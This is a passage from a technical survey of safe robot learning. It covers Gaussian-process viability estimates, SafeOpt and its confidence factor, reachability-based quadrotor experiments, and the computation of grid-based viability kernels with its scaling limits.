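1. The learner computes the optimistic set, the cautious set and the estimated measure $\hat\Lambda$ of each state, which is the size of the optimistic set at that state.
2. It lists the actions in the current state that belong to the cautious set.
3. The robot takes the action on the list with the highest variance. If the list is empty, it takes the action with the highest probability of exceeding $\lambda_{\text{caut}}$.
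4. If the robot fails, the learner records a zero for the pair and restarts the robot in a random state from the cautious set. Otherwise it records $\hat\Lambda(s')$ for the next state.
5. The learner refits the Gaussian process to all the records so far.

Taking the most uncertain action on the list gives the model the most information per trial and also leads the robot into states it has rarely visited. The restart in step 4 is easy in a simulator but can be laborious on hardware, where someone may have to return a running machine to a particular height and speed.

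By using the Gaussian process, Heim and colleagues give up the guarantee that the estimate converges to the true measure. They also cannot rule out failures during learning, even with a reasonable prior.

### Two simulated tests

Heim and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulation, on a continuous version of the spaceship and on a runner with a springy leg.

The spaceship's state $s$ is its distance below the top of its range, with the ground at $s = 2$. Its thrust $a$ can take any value from 0 to 0.5, and it moves according to

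$$\dot s = 0.1 + \tanh(0.75\,s) - a$$

The ship can change its thrust only once per second. Gravity gets stronger as the ship descends, and below $s \approx 0.57$ it exceeds the maximum thrust, so about 72% of the range from 0 to 2 is unviable. A ship that starts at $s = 0.6$ and uses full thrust throughout still takes about seven seconds to crash. The learner therefore gets no certain evidence of danger until about seven decisions after the crash has become unavoidable.

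Heim and colleagues made this test harder by choosing a bad prior. Most of the initial optimistic set and a substantial part of the initial cautious set lay outside the true viable set. They set the thresholds low at first so that the ship would explore quickly, then raised them a little with every sample. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the true set. The ship crashed in 8% of the samples, or about 20 times.

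The runner is a point mass on a springy leg, like the one described earlier, and it sets its landing angle once per hop. It has a mass of 80 kilograms and a massless leg one metre long with a stiffness of 8,200 newtons per metre. Falling and reversing direction both count as failures.

This test was meant to resemble the realistic case of an engineer with a poor simulator. Heim and colleagues took the prior's covariance, which describes how quickly the measure changes from one pair to the next, from a model whose spring was 20% too soft. They reasoned that a crude simulation can still get such qualitative properties right. The prior mean is usually more sensitive to simulator errors, so they instead set it around a single operating point, close to a gait that the runner can repeat indefinitely.

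The set therefore started small and conservative, and it stayed conservative as it grew to cover nearly all of the viable set. Learning took 500 samples, of which about 40 (again 8%) were failures.

The 8% failure rate is hard to evaluate. Heim and colleagues say that the estimated measure greatly reduces failures during learning, but they report no failure rate for a learner that explores without it. They also give only one rate per system, with no spread over repeated runs. The rate counts only crashes, not the earlier samples in which a crash was already unavoidable. For example, if each of the spaceship's 20 crashes followed three samples in unviable states, the ship would have spent 60 of its 250 samples in such states.

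The learner also had help that a robot in unknown conditions would lack. Both systems are small, so Heim and colleagues could compute the true viable sets by brute force, and they say that this made it easy to choose reasonable parameters for the Gaussian process. Without the true sets, choosing those parameters is a separate problem, and the answer depends heavily on the system. The softer spring in the runner test makes the procedure somewhat more realistic, because an engineer could do the same with an imperfect simulator. But the engineer would still need a simulator, even though the learning rule doesn't use one.

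Whether forty falls are acceptable depends on the robot. Heim and colleagues recommend the method where failures are "costly but not critical", and they give soft robots and small to mid-sized legged robots as examples. In his thesis, Heim adds that such a robot should be sturdy enough to survive a few failures, easy to reset, and unable to do unacceptable damage to its user or surroundings when it fails. He also argues for limiting failures because they are usually uninformative, so a learner that stays mostly among viable pairs wastes fewer samples.

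### Sharp edges and outdated samples

Many of the runner's failures occurred along the lower edge of the viable set. The safety measure drops abruptly to zero there because the simulator returns a failure for physically impossible combinations of height and landing angle, such as starting with the foot underground. At most edges, the measure shrinks gradually to zero, so the learner can infer where the set ends before reaching it. Heim and colleagues found that the estimate approached these edges with few or no failures.

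An abrupt drop in the measure causes many failures because the model predicts similar values for neighbouring pairs. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 0.1, and the correlation between two neighbouring pairs is 0.9. If the learner's only measurement is 0.2 at one pair, the model predicts 0.18 at its neighbour, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. This gives a probability of more than 99.99% that the neighbour is viable, although it may lie just beyond the edge. At a gradual edge, the measured value might be 0.02 instead. The model would then predict 0.018 at the neighbour and give a probability of about 66% that it is viable, so a cautious learner would stay away. At the abrupt edge, the learner has to fail repeatedly because each failure corrects the model only for nearby pairs.

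Outdated samples cause a different kind of error. The learner records each sample using its estimate at that moment, and the algorithm never revises the record. This did no harm in the spaceship's table, because each new trial replaced the old entry, but a Gaussian process fits all the records together. In the five flights from state 3, the learner recorded 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the pair (3, 1). A model that gave these four records equal weight would predict about 1.5, and the learner would keep treating an unviable pair as viable. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that old samples can interfere with newer ones and suggest looking for a principled way to keep only the informative ones, which would also reduce the amount of computation.

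Heim and colleagues see a further inefficiency in the model, which treats two state-action pairs as similar if their states and actions have similar numerical values. On the spaceship, thrust 1 and thrust 2 in state 3 count as similar, yet only thrust 2 saves the ship. Thrust 1 in state 1 and thrust 2 in state 2 differ in both state and action, but they must have exactly the same measure because both lead to state 1. A model that based similarity on where pairs lead would need fewer samples, but the researchers do not know how to define similarity that way.

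### Learning only what one controller needs

The algorithm chooses actions to learn, but a working robot also has a task to perform. Heim and colleagues left open how to balance the two. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) approach this problem in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* by asking how much of the viable set a robot needs to know.

A learner can need less by settling for a smaller set that is safe in its own right. A control constraint is a set of state-action pairs in which every pair leads to a state that also has a pair in the set. It is the counterpart of a control-invariant set, which contains only states. The viable set is the largest control constraint. On the spaceship, the set containing only the pair (1, 1) is also a control constraint, because thrust 1 keeps the ship hovering in state 1. The set containing only (1, 0) is not, even though the pair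 is viable, because it leads to state 2, for which the set has no action.

A small control constraint can sometimes be learned in very few trials and without a crash. Since the spaceship is deterministic, one trial of (1, 1) proves that the ship can hover in state 1 forever. However, the constraint then allows the ship to do nothing else. In a continuous state space, a single trial would not be enough, because a robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

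The other way is to learn a constraint for one particular controller. Suppose a safety filter replaces each action the controller proposes with the closest action that the constraint allows. If the constraint were the true viable set, the filter would always output the closest viable action. Massiani and colleagues ask which other constraints would produce the same actions. They define the critical set as the unviable state-action pairs whose state is in the kernel and whose action is at least as close to the controller's proposal as the closest viable action is. They prove that a constraint containing the closest viable actions gives the same controller as the full viable set if and only if it contains no pair from the critical set. They call such a constraint admissible.

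Excluding the critical set is enough to guarantee that the filter chooses a viable action. The constraint contains the closest viable action, so the filter never has to choose one further away. Any unviable action at that distance or nearer is in the critical set, which the constraint excludes.

An admissible constraint may contain unviable pairs if they are too far from the controller's proposals for the filter to choose them. Suppose the spaceship's controller always asks for thrust 1.4, and the filter applies the closest allowed level. With the true viable set as the constraint, the ship would use thrust 1 in states 1 and 2 and thrust 2 in state 3. The only critical pair is (3, 1). The constraint has to contain (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2) and exclude (3, 1), and the other eight pairs make no difference. For example, the constraint can wrongly allow thrust 0 in state 3, because the filter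 will still choose thrust 2, which is closer to 1.4.

The robot can learn such a constraint just by following its filtered controller. While the constraint still allows a critical pair, the filter may select that pair, and the robot then gathers the evidence for excluding it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a learner usually has to depart from its currently preferred policy to explore enough.

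On the five-state spaceship, this approach avoids few crashes. If all 12 entries start at 3 and the ship starts each flight in state 3, the filter chooses thrust 1 four times, and the ship crashes from state 4 each time, before the entry for (3, 1) reaches zero and the filter switches to thrust 2. Learning the full table takes five crashes, one more than this, because it also requires the ship to use thrust 0 in state 3. The constraint doesn't have to be correct in state 4, but under this update rule the learner can exclude (3, 1) only after every thrust in state 4 has crashed the ship.

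Massiani and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated continuous spaceship with thrusts from 0 to 0.8. They kept the Gaussian process but let a given controller choose the actions. The controller set the thrust to 0.7 minus 0.3 times the height, so it fired harder when the ship was lower. They started with a conservative constraint and ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps, adjusting the model's parameters after each batch of ten.

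The ship failed four times in 196 samples, or about 2%, and the last failure came in episode 15. The learned constraint was 43% smaller than the viable set, but the filtered controller's thrust differed from the best safe choice by an average of 2% of the thrust range and at most 10%. The controller kept the ship safe when it started from nearly any state in the kernel. The failure rate can't be compared directly with the 8% from 2019, because this ship had a stronger engine and learning began from a cautious estimate instead of a deliberately bad one.

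Massiani and colleagues repeated the test with a controller that chose thrusts uniformly at random. It could propose any action, so every state-action pair leading out of the kernel was critical, and the learner had to find the whole boundary of the viable set. After 197 samples, the learner's estimate was 9% smaller than the true set. They do not report how many failures this took.

An admissible constraint is valid only for the controller that the robot used to learn it. For example, the constraint that the spaceship learned over the four crashes allows thrusts 0 and 2 in state 3. If the controller outputs thrust 0.9 instead of 1.4, the filter chooses the closer allowed thrust, which is now 0 instead of 2, and the ship crashes. A robot that learns its task by reinforcement learning changes its controller constantly, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues leave open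 how much extra exploration this requires.

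## How can a robot learn on hardware when it must never fail?

In the 2019 algorithm, only a crash gives the learner a value that is certain. If even one crash is unacceptable, the learner has to identify dangerous actions without trying them. To make this possible, engineers supply a starting region they already know is safe and a limit on how fast safety can change between neighbouring points. A good result at one point then shows that nearby points are also safe. The robot also has to measure something that worsens before a failure, because a yes-or-no failure signal gives no warning.

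The simplest limit of this kind is a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope a function can have. Suppose an engineer tunes one controller gain, scores every trial, and counts any score below 3 as unsafe. If the current gain scores 5 and $L = 10$, every gain within 0.2 of it must score at least 3. A trial at the edge of that range might score 4, which would mean that gains up to 0.1 further on are also safe. The steps shrink as the score approaches the threshold, so the learner never crosses a band of unsafe gains to reach a safe region on the other side. If the true constant were 20 instead of 10, a trial 0.2 away from the first gain could score as low as 1.

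No finite $L$ fits a function that drops suddenly, so this assumption rules out the abrupt edges where the 2019 runner kept falling.

### Learning the missing forces in flight

In 2014, Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used this idea to learn the forces that a rough model leaves out. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed the method further. In both papers a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, learned to follow a changing target altitude. The later model of its height $h$ and vertical speed $v$ is

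$$\dot h = v, \qquad \dot v = k_T u + k_0 - 9.8 + d(h, v)$$

where $u$ is the thrust command, from 0 to 1. To find the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$, the researchers put the vehicle on a scale and measured how much lighter it became as the thrust rose. The disturbance $d$ stands for everything else that accelerates the vehicle. The failure set consisted of the floor, at 0 metres, and the ceiling, at 2.8 metres.

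The designer first chooses a cautious bound on $d$. A computer then uses this bound to calculate the worst-case reachability value $V$ of each state on a grid. While $V$ is positive, the learning controller may take any action. When $V$ reaches zero, a safety controller overrides the learning controller with the action that raises $V$ fastest.

Suppose that in the model, full thrust slows a descent at 5 metres per second squared. A vehicle descending at 2 metres per second would then need 0.40 metres to stop. If the disturbance is bounded at 1.5 metres per second squared, the safety controller uses a deceleration of 3.5 and takes over 0.57 metres above the floor. If the real disturbance were 3, the vehicle would need 1 metre to stop and would hit the floor. A bound that is too wide is safe but can leave the vehicle little or no room to fly.

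The vehicle can tighten the bound using its own data. It measures its acceleration and subtracts the model's prediction to get a sample of $d$ at that state. A Gaussian process uses these samples to predict $d$ at states the vehicle has not visited, and the new bound at each state is the interval that contains $d$ with 95% probability. The computer then recalculates $V$ with the new bound.

The vehicle can stay safe even if these intervals are wrong at some states. Every level set of $V$ is control-invariant under the assumed disturbances, and a vehicle can leave such a set only by crossing its boundary. The two papers therefore prove that the vehicle is safe if, for some level between zero and its current $V$, the bound is correct at every state on the boundary, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

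Even this condition is difficult to check. A 95% interval at each state generally gives less than 95% confidence in a whole boundary. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the chance that all 25 intervals were correct would be only 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, which makes that chance higher, and Fisac and colleagues give a way to estimate it. But the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 sample states at a time, so in the flights they checked only the current state, which takes less computation.

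This check computes the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound, given everything the vehicle has measured since it calculated $V$. The probability starts at 95%. If new measurements shift the predicted disturbance by one standard deviation and leave its uncertainty unchanged, it falls to 83%. When the probability drops below a threshold, the safety controller takes over until the probability recovers. While the controller acts, $V$ will hold steady or rise at that moment with at least the computed probability, which is a weaker guarantee than staying safe for all time.

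### What happened on the quadrotors

In their first flight, Fisac and colleagues used a fixed bound of 1.5 metres per second squared, set every parameter of the learning controller to zero and started the quadrotor in mid-air. It fell freely until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it a small distance above the floor. Control then switched rapidly between the two controllers for some time. After about 40 seconds the learning controller was able to make the vehicle climb, and after 60 seconds the vehicle was roughly following the target, which alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. From then on the safety controller took over only during the fast descents, and the vehicle did not crash at any point in the flight.

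The overrides slowed the learning, because the learning controller learns little about its own commands while the safety controller is moving the vehicle. Akametalu and colleagues had already reduced this problem in simulation by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the safe set. With this penalty, a cart that had to swing up a pole without running off its track learned faster and needed fewer overrides.

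In a second flight, the quadrotor replaced its disturbance bound with a learned one after 10 seconds. The learned bound was too narrow because it was based on little data, so the safe set was too large. Shortly afterwards, the quadrotor measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, and the safety controller intervened several times to keep the vehicle from following its target down towards the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the quadrotor computed a third safe set, larger than the first and smaller than the second, and low confidence caused no more overrides. The quadrotor stayed inside this final set throughout the flight, even before computing it.

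Fisac and colleagues also tested a disturbance that the model did not include. They aimed a fan at a lighter quadrotor from the ground, tilting the fan slightly upwards so that the airflow was stronger near the floor. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with it, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

Akametalu and colleagues had tried a harsher test, in which the initial bound on the disturbance was ten times smaller than in their previous experiment. Under the standard method, which has no check, the vehicle hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the state with the highest computed $V$ and waited there until it had a better model. The theory did not guarantee that retreating would work, because the real disturbance was already outside the bound.

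These results come from few flights, and the learning controller governed only vertical motion, with two or three state variables. The fan's effect also grew gradually as the vehicle descended, which left the vehicle more room to retreat than a disturbance that arrived at full strength would.

### Expanding a set of controller settings

Parrot's AR.Drone 2.0, another quadrotor, has a proprietary on-board controller whose dynamics outsiders do not know. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a controller for it without a model of its dynamics. They adapted SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published the same year. SafeOpt is a form of safe Bayesian optimisation, so it fits a statistical model to past trials and uses the model to choose the next one. Here each trial tests one complete controller, and the model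 is a Gaussian process that predicts the score $J(a)$ of the settings $a$.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often tries settings far from the current ones because they are the most informative. SafeOpt may try only settings that satisfy a confidence-bound rule:

$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \geq J_{\min}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $J_{\min}$ the safety threshold and $\beta$ a factor that sets how cautious the rule is. Berkenkamp and colleagues used $\beta = 2$.

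For example, suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is −1. A setting far from all the data has a lower bound of −2, so the robot may not try it. If a noise-free trial scores 0.5, a neighbouring setting with correlation 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Its lower bound is −0.42, so the robot may try it. A setting with correlation 0.5 has a lower bound of −1.48, so the robot may not try it until a trial closer to it succeeds.

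SafeOpt narrows the permitted settings to those that might be the best and those whose trial might expand the permitted set. It then tries the one with the widest confidence interval.

The drone had to move one metre sideways, and each trial lasted five seconds. Each trial used two gains, one for the position error and one for velocity, chosen from 10,000 possible combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly. The first few trials stayed close to them, and later ones spread out across the safe region. In 30 trials the drone never scored below the threshold, and it ended with a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

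In this experiment, "safe" means scoring above a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that unstable controllers score much lower if the trial is long enough, so a reasonable score probably indicates stability. This criterion is weaker than viability, because a controller can score well for five seconds and still fail later or from another starting state. The threshold must also be below the starting controller's score, or the algorithm could not classify any neighbouring setting as safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) presents a later version of the algorithm that separates safety from performance by modelling one or more safety functions alongside the score.

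### Why exploring states requires a way back

The drone could test each pair of gains in a fresh trial. This is harder for a robot that explores states, because it has to go to a state to try it, and the actions available next depend on where it is.

In the five-state spaceship example, a learner that applied the confidence-bound rule to the safety margin could enter state 4 because the margin there is positive, even though a crash is certain from that state.

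Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) addressed this problem with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It adds a state to the safe set only if the robot can reach it safely and return safely to states already in the set. If the ship's safe set starts as states 1 and 2, where it can hover, this rule excludes state 4 and also state 3, which is viable but offers no way back up. The resulting set, {1, 2}, is control-invariant but smaller than the kernel, so requiring a way back is sufficient for safety but can exclude viable states.

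To check for a way back, the robot has to know where its actions lead. An earlier rule by Moldovan and Abbeel allowed for uncertainty about this. As Fisac and colleagues describe it, the robot may explore only while the estimated probability that it can return to its starting state remains high enough. Moldovan and Abbeel demonstrated the rule in grid worlds, which Fisac and colleagues consider too simple to capture the dynamics that make real robots dangerous.

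Watching the state during a trial can also help with tuning. SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe settings because it has to complete every trial it starts. *GoSafe* (2021), by Baumann and colleagues, adds a backup controller that can interrupt a trial. The robot can then test a setting that might be unsafe, as long as the backup takes over while it can still prevent a failure. Sukhija and colleagues designed GoSafeOpt, an extension for systems with more dimensions, and tested it on a robot arm.

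### The constant that nobody knows

The safety of the confidence-bound rule depends on its factor $\beta$. In the example above, the rule permits the neighbouring setting with correlation 0.9 when $\beta$ is 2 or 3, but forbids it when $\beta$ is 4, because the setting's lower bound falls to −1.29. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines how researchers choose $\beta$. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, as did Turchetta and colleagues, while Baumann and colleagues used 3 and Sukhija and colleagues used 4, but none of these values comes from the theorem that is supposed to guarantee safety.

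A valid choice, if the permitted probability of an error is $\delta$, is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\eta}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\eta}K_t\right)\right)}$$

Here $R$ bounds the measurement noise, $\eta$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and $K_t$ holds the covariances between the settings tried so far. An engineer can compute or estimate all three, but $B$ is harder to determine. It is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function in the function space defined by the chosen covariance. This norm grows with the size of the function and with how sharply it varies.

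Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets engineers calculate a value for $B$ from what they can realistically know. Engineers cannot use trials to determine $B$ either, because the trials would already have to be safe.

A test of how much this matters ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10. For such functions, the formula gives a $\beta$ of at least 10, compared with the customary 2. In the table, performance is how far the chosen setting's score is above the threshold, as a share of the best possible margin.

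| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, formula with $B = 2.5$ | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, formula with $B = 10$ | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, formula with $B = 20$ | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
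| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct $B$, SafeOpt made no errors, but in nearly a third of the runs it never started exploring. Doubling $B$ as a precaution raised that share to two thirds. Berkenkamp and colleagues had suggested that an engineer can usually find cautious parameters for the Gaussian process even when the exact ones are unknown. Fiedler and colleagues reply that caution can stop exploration, and that nobody can say which values for the norm would be cautious.

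These were artificial functions of one variable, so the percentages do not predict how often a robot would crash. But on average, about 96% of the runs with $\beta = 2$ finished without a violation, so the drone's 30 safe trials are what one would expect even from a method without a valid guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed $\beta$ can work well in practice, but they object to using it where a single failure is unacceptable, because the engineer cannot tune $\beta$ there by trial and error.

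The 95% intervals for the quadrotors with learned disturbances also depend on a Gaussian process whose assumptions may not fit the real forces. The online check reduces the danger, but it uses the same Gaussian process.

### Replacing the constant

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, bases safety on a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. If a trial at setting $a$ gives the score $y$, a setting $a'$ becomes permissible when

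$$y - E - L\,|a - a'| \geq J_{\min}$$

This is the rule from the one-gain example, with an allowance for noise. With $E = 0.5$, the score of 5 would establish that gains within 0.15 of the tested gain are safe, instead of 0.2. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among the permissible settings but doesn't determine which ones are permissible, so an engineer can adjust $\beta$ without affecting safety. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores the whole region it could safely reach, and they suspect that it can get stuck in unusual cases.

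An engineer may be able to judge the steepest plausible slope of a score, $L$, more easily than an abstract norm, but $L$ is still an assumption. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible on a robot whose score function is unknown. They also reject estimating $L$ from trials, for the same reason they reject estimating $B$ that way.

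Menn and colleagues (2024) used a Lipschitz-based method to tune a car's steering controller, according to the survey *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). The survey also cites reports of safety violations when the parameters of the Gaussian process were wrong.

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) followed with a hardware test of a new algorithm, CoLSAFE, which replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements and so takes less computation. The paper compares CoLSAFE with SafeOpt in simulation and on a real Franka arm with seven joints. The arm had to reach a target position without hitting an obstacle while the algorithm tuned its controller. This guarantee, too, depends on a number that someone has to choose before the first trial, here a Lipschitz constant of 1.75.

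Most safe optimisation algorithms assume that noise is equally strong everywhere and rarely extreme. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, say this is untrue in many applications. They derive a high-probability bound on the noise that also covers noise with frequent extreme values, and they tested their algorithm by tuning a simulated Franka arm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) constructs confidence bounds differently and proves that each trial is safe with high probability, but the proof still assumes that some safe settings are already known.

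A filter that relies on a Gaussian process may also become unable to certify any action as safe in the middle of a run. Fisac and colleagues' vehicle would then retreat. The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) instead tries actions chosen to gather the missing information before the system leaves the safe set. The method is provably safe with high probability if the controller can take measurements often enough.

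## How are viable sets computed exhaustively, and why does that stop at a few dimensions?

A crash in a simulator uses only computing time, so the simplest way to find the viable set of a small system is to try every action in every state. Heim and colleagues found the true sets for their spaceship and runner this way. This brute-force method scales poorly because each added variable multiplies the number of trials.

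### The grid algorithm

To compute a viable set exhaustively, the engineer divides the continuous system into a grid and applies the striking-out procedure from the five-state spaceship example. Heim and Spröwitz ran this algorithm on their two simulated runners in three steps.

1. Pick a finite list of values for each state and action variable. The runners had 800 heights and 800 landing angles, which makes 640,000 state-action pairs.
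2. Simulate each pair once, up to the top of the next hop, and store the new height or a failure.
3. Strike out the pairs that failed, then those whose next state has no pairs left, until a round removes nothing.

The surviving pairs are the viable set, which also gives the kernel and the safety measure. Step 2 does all the simulating, and step 3 only looks up stored results. For these runners, nearly all the removals in step 3 happened in the first round, because almost every pair that survived one hop was viable.

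Saint-Pierre published a viability algorithm of this kind in 1994. Grid solvers for the reachability equation, such as the one used for the quadrotor flights, are closely related but store a value for each state instead of a label.

### What each extra variable costs

With 100 values per variable, a runner with one state variable and one action variable has 10,000 state-action pairs. Each further variable multiplies that number by 100.

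Heim and Spröwitz faced this problem with their one-legged hopping robot, which has eight state variables and two motor torques. They cut the ten variables to four: the height and forward speed at the top of each hop, the landing angle, and a factor that scales the leg's thrust. A low-level controller controlled the joints. The reduction works only if that controller reaches the requested landing angle accurately and returns the leg to the same posture before the next hop. Otherwise, two hops with the same four numbers could end differently, and one table entry could not describe both.

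Even then they used a coarse grid of 160,000 points, equivalent to 20 values per variable. Tuning the leg's stiffness took 12 rounds with 25 candidate designs each, and about 3.5 hours on a 28-core computer. If simulation took up all of that time, each hop cost one core about 7 milliseconds. At that price, a grid with 100 values per variable would take the same computer this long:

| State and action variables | Pairs | Time on 28 cores |
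|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 7 hours |
| 6 | 1 million million | 8 years |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 800 million years |

The Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 degrees of freedom, each with a position, a velocity and a motor command. That makes 87 variables, or $10^{174}$ pairs. Even a grid with only two values per variable would have about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ pairs, over a million times more than in the last row of the table.

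Faster computers don't help much, because a machine with 100 times the speed and memory can handle only one more dimension. Heim and Spröwitz report that more efficient algorithms can generally handle six to ten dimensions, but only for particular classes of system. They also acknowledge that reducing the number of dimensions, as they did for the hopping robot, is rarely enough on its own for a real machine.

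### What a finite grid gets wrong

A simulated step almost never ends exactly on a grid point, so the program has to round the result to one, usually the nearest. This rounding can make a state look safe when failure from it is unavoidable.

Suppose a spaceship sinks by 0.04 per step even at full thrust, and the grid points are 0.1 apart. If the ship starts 0.5 below the top of its range, one step takes it to 0.54, which the program rounds back to 0.5. In the table, the ship can therefore hover there forever. If the ground is at 2, the ship actually crashes after 38 steps. The same rounding happens at every grid point, so the program finds that the whole range is viable when the true kernel is empty. Shortening the time step without making the grid finer makes the error worse, because the ship moves even less per step.

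A grid can also make the computed viable set too small. If a runner survives only with a landing angle between 12.3 and 12.7 degrees, a grid of whole degrees contains no viable action, so the program deletes a viable state.

The sinking spaceship is a counterexample to Heim and Spröwitz's claim that a coarser grid makes the computed set more conservative and does not mislabel points inside it. Their claim may well have held for their two runners, where survival over a single simulated hop determined almost every label and the rounding rarely mattered.

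Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that existing viability algorithms typically give guarantees only in the limit, as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. At any practical spacing, the computed kernel may be too large in some places and too small in others. Standard grid solvers for the reachability equation have the same limitation.

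### Bounding the error from both sides

As a remedy, Tabbara and colleagues propose reasoning about whole grid cells instead of single points. They assume a known Lipschitz constant $L$ for the transition map, which limits how far apart two neighbouring states can be after one step with the same action. The program simulates a step from the centre of a cell with half-width $r$. Every other state in the cell must land within $Lr$ of the result in each coordinate, and the program lists all the cells that this region touches.

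It then computes two values for each cell. The pessimistic value takes the lowest safety margin that could occur in the cell and assumes that the system always lands in the worst cell on the list:

$$\underline V(c) = \min\Big(\underline{\text{margin}}(c),\ \max_a \min_{c'} \underline V(c')\Big)$$

Here $c'$ runs over the cells that action $a$ might lead to from cell $c$. This is the worst-case reachability equation, with the grid's uncertainty in place of the disturbance. The optimistic value uses the highest possible margin and the best of the cells $c'$.

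Every state in a cell is safe if the cell's pessimistic value is positive, and doomed if its optimistic value is zero or negative. The program splits the undecided cells in half and tries again. If an engineer treats any leftover cells as unsafe, the computed safe set contains no doomed states, whatever the resolution.

In the sinking spaceship example, a ship that starts in the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 sinks by 0.04 in one step and lands between 0.54 and 0.64, a range that touches two cells. The pessimistic calculation assumes the ship enters the deeper cell each time until it reaches the ground, so the program certifies nothing as safe. The optimistic calculation lets the ship stay in the same cell, which leaves that cell undecided. After two rounds of halving, the cells are 0.025 wide, so a step of 0.04 always carries the ship out of its cell and the program can certify that the ship is doomed.

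Tabbara and colleagues tested the avoidance version on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must avoid a round obstacle and stay on the map. Using a grid with 120 cells along each of the three state variables, the program certified 56% of the cells as safe and 27% as certain to lead to failure, and left 17% undecided. The researchers then simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and the car kept at least the guaranteed margin every time.

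In their other timed examples, the system had to reach a target as well as avoid failure on the way. They ran these examples on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory.

| System | State variables | Time | Share of state space decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (no control) | 2 | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
| Point mass steered by acceleration | 4 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
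| Bicycle model with speed and steering | 5 | 64 s | 11.5% |

The bicycle's run time is short because the program ran out of memory in the ninth round of splitting, so the table gives the result after eight. Splitting only the undecided cells saves a great deal of work, but the program still has to store every cell and the list of cells it can lead to. For a general nonlinear system on an ordinary computer, the program could handle four state variables but not five.

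In one test, the car also had to reach a target. The new method solved this problem in under 3 seconds, while an established reachability solver took 8,046 seconds on a grid of similar resolution and gave no guarantee. The comparison is not exact because the older solver treats time as continuous.

In these tests each controlled system could choose from only three to nine actions. A verdict of "safe" still holds if the real machine has more actions, but a verdict of "doomed" may not, because one of the extra actions might save it. The guarantees also assume that the model is exact and that the engineer knows $L$. The second assumption is a problem for legged robots, because a foot that just catches on a step and a foot that just clears it can lead to very different states, and no moderate $L$ allows for so large a difference.

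### Fitting the boundary with support vector machines

A grid stores a label for every cell, including the many cells deep inside the kernel or far outside it. Deffuant, Chapel and Martin (2007), in *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines*, replaced the labels with a formula for the kernel's boundary. A support vector machine is a classifier that learns to separate two groups of labelled points. It computes

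$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a training point $x_i$ in one group and −1 for a point in the other, $k$ measures how similar two points are, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. The sign of $f(x)$ gives the group. Most weights are usually zero when the groups separate cleanly, so only points near the boundary remain in the formula.

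The procedure first labels the grid states outside the failure set +1 and fits $f$. It then searches each of these states for an action that leads to a next state with positive $f$, and changes the label to −1 if it finds none. It fits $f$ again and repeats the search. Deffuant and colleagues state conditions on the classifier under which the result converges to the true kernel.

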